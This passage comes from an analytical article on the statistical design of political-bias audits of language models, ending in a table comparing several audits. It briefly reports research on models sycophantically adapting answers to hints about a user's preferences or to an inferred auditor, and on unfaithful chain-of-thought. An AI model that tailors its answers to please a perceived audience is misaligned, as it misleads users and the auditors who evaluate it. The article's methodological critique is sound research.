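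The researchers leave open whether political bias is the explanation. Die Linke, at the other end of the spectrum, also had a higher rejection rate than the centrist parties, so the model may simply challenge statements about controversial parties more often. They add that they had no equally extreme left-wing party for comparison.

Imprecise answers are the nearest equivalent to hedges in this study, although they include irrelevant and nonsensical replies. Their rate is 20.0% for the two right-leaning parties and 21.1% for the two left-leaning ones. This gap of about −1 point isn't significant, even with every answer counted separately. It doesn't show that GPT-4o hedged evenly on partisan rumours, because a false statement about a right-wing party, such as that the AfD opposes border controls, isn't necessarily a belief popular on the right. Auditors should report all the answer categories,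 since the study found a large difference in plain rejections but almost none in imprecise answers.

### Large counts and few independent items

Other recent audits collect far more data than the Post did, but the kind of data differs between them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) placed models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views. It varied the wording, language, order of the options and other features, which produced 5,400 configurations per model. The paper describes statistical significance as "close to automatic" for a genuine effect with that many configurations, and recommends looking at the size of effects instead. This thoroughly tests how stable a model's score on the questionnaire is, but every configuration uses the same questionnaire, and another set of political statements could give a different score.

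In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt their answers to hints about a user's preferences. The political part of their data had 100 samples per side in each condition. These samples came from 20 scenarios, so the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenarios.

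*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) is closer to the design a hedging audit needs, because it used 500 survey items with six models and checked its result with a multilevel model that includes variation between items and between language models. Its exact test across models compares left and right versions of a prompt and treats each model as one observation. With six models, the smallest possible P value is 2/64, or about 0.03, and it occurs only if all six lean the same way. A test across individual items had much more power, but the paper uses it as a check and not as the main evidence. This is sensible for a claim about language models in general, since 500 answers from one model don't show how a seventh model would behave.

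### The audits side by side

In the table, each audit is judged on the partisan or between-model difference it reports. "Noise covered" means that the audit's design measures or reduces the noise, even if the published intervals don't include it.

| Audit and design | Reported gap | Noise covered | Noise omitted or still large | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul: 6 models, 30 policy questions, 5 draws | 80% left-only answers for GPT-5.5, 7% for Gemini | Draws; labels checked by a second judge | Choice of questions; one short-answer prompt | Large differences hold for this prompt; close ranks don't |
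| The critic's rerun: 2 models, 30 and then 19 questions | GPT-5.5 falls from 80% to 34%, then to 15.8% | Draws; three versions of the prompt; several judges | Choice of questions; exclusions chosen after the Post's results | Strong evidence that the prompt matters; final rates very uncertain |
| Harrison on the Stanford study: 24 models, 30 questions, over 10,000 raters | Nearly all models seen as left-leaning on 18 questions | Differences between raters; a neutral prompt | Choice of questions | Good measure of how people see these answers, not of hedging |
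| Anthropic: 6 models, 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | Even-handedness of 94–97% for four models, 89% for GPT-5, 66% for Llama 4 | Many topics and tasks; graders compared | Possible clustering by topic; different system prompts | Llama clearly lower; order of the top four uncertain; no signed gap |
| OpenAI: 4 models, about 500 prompts on 100 topics | Charged liberal prompts reduce objectivity more; size not stated | Five political slants per topic | Differences in tone between prompts; no interval stated for the asymmetry | A direction to test again, without a usable estimate |
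| Lachenmaier and colleagues: 3 models, 147 party positions, 3 draws | GPT-4o rejects 60.5% of falsehoods about the AfD, 26–40% for other parties | Draws; six verbs; several annotators | Few positions in subgroups; two parties per side | AfD difference holds; a general left–right gap isn't established |
| Gema and colleagues: 20 political scenarios, 100 samples per side and condition | Main results compare kinds of hint, not sides | Choice of scenarios, through clustered intervals | Few political scenarios | Suitable intervals, but no evidence on a hedging gap |
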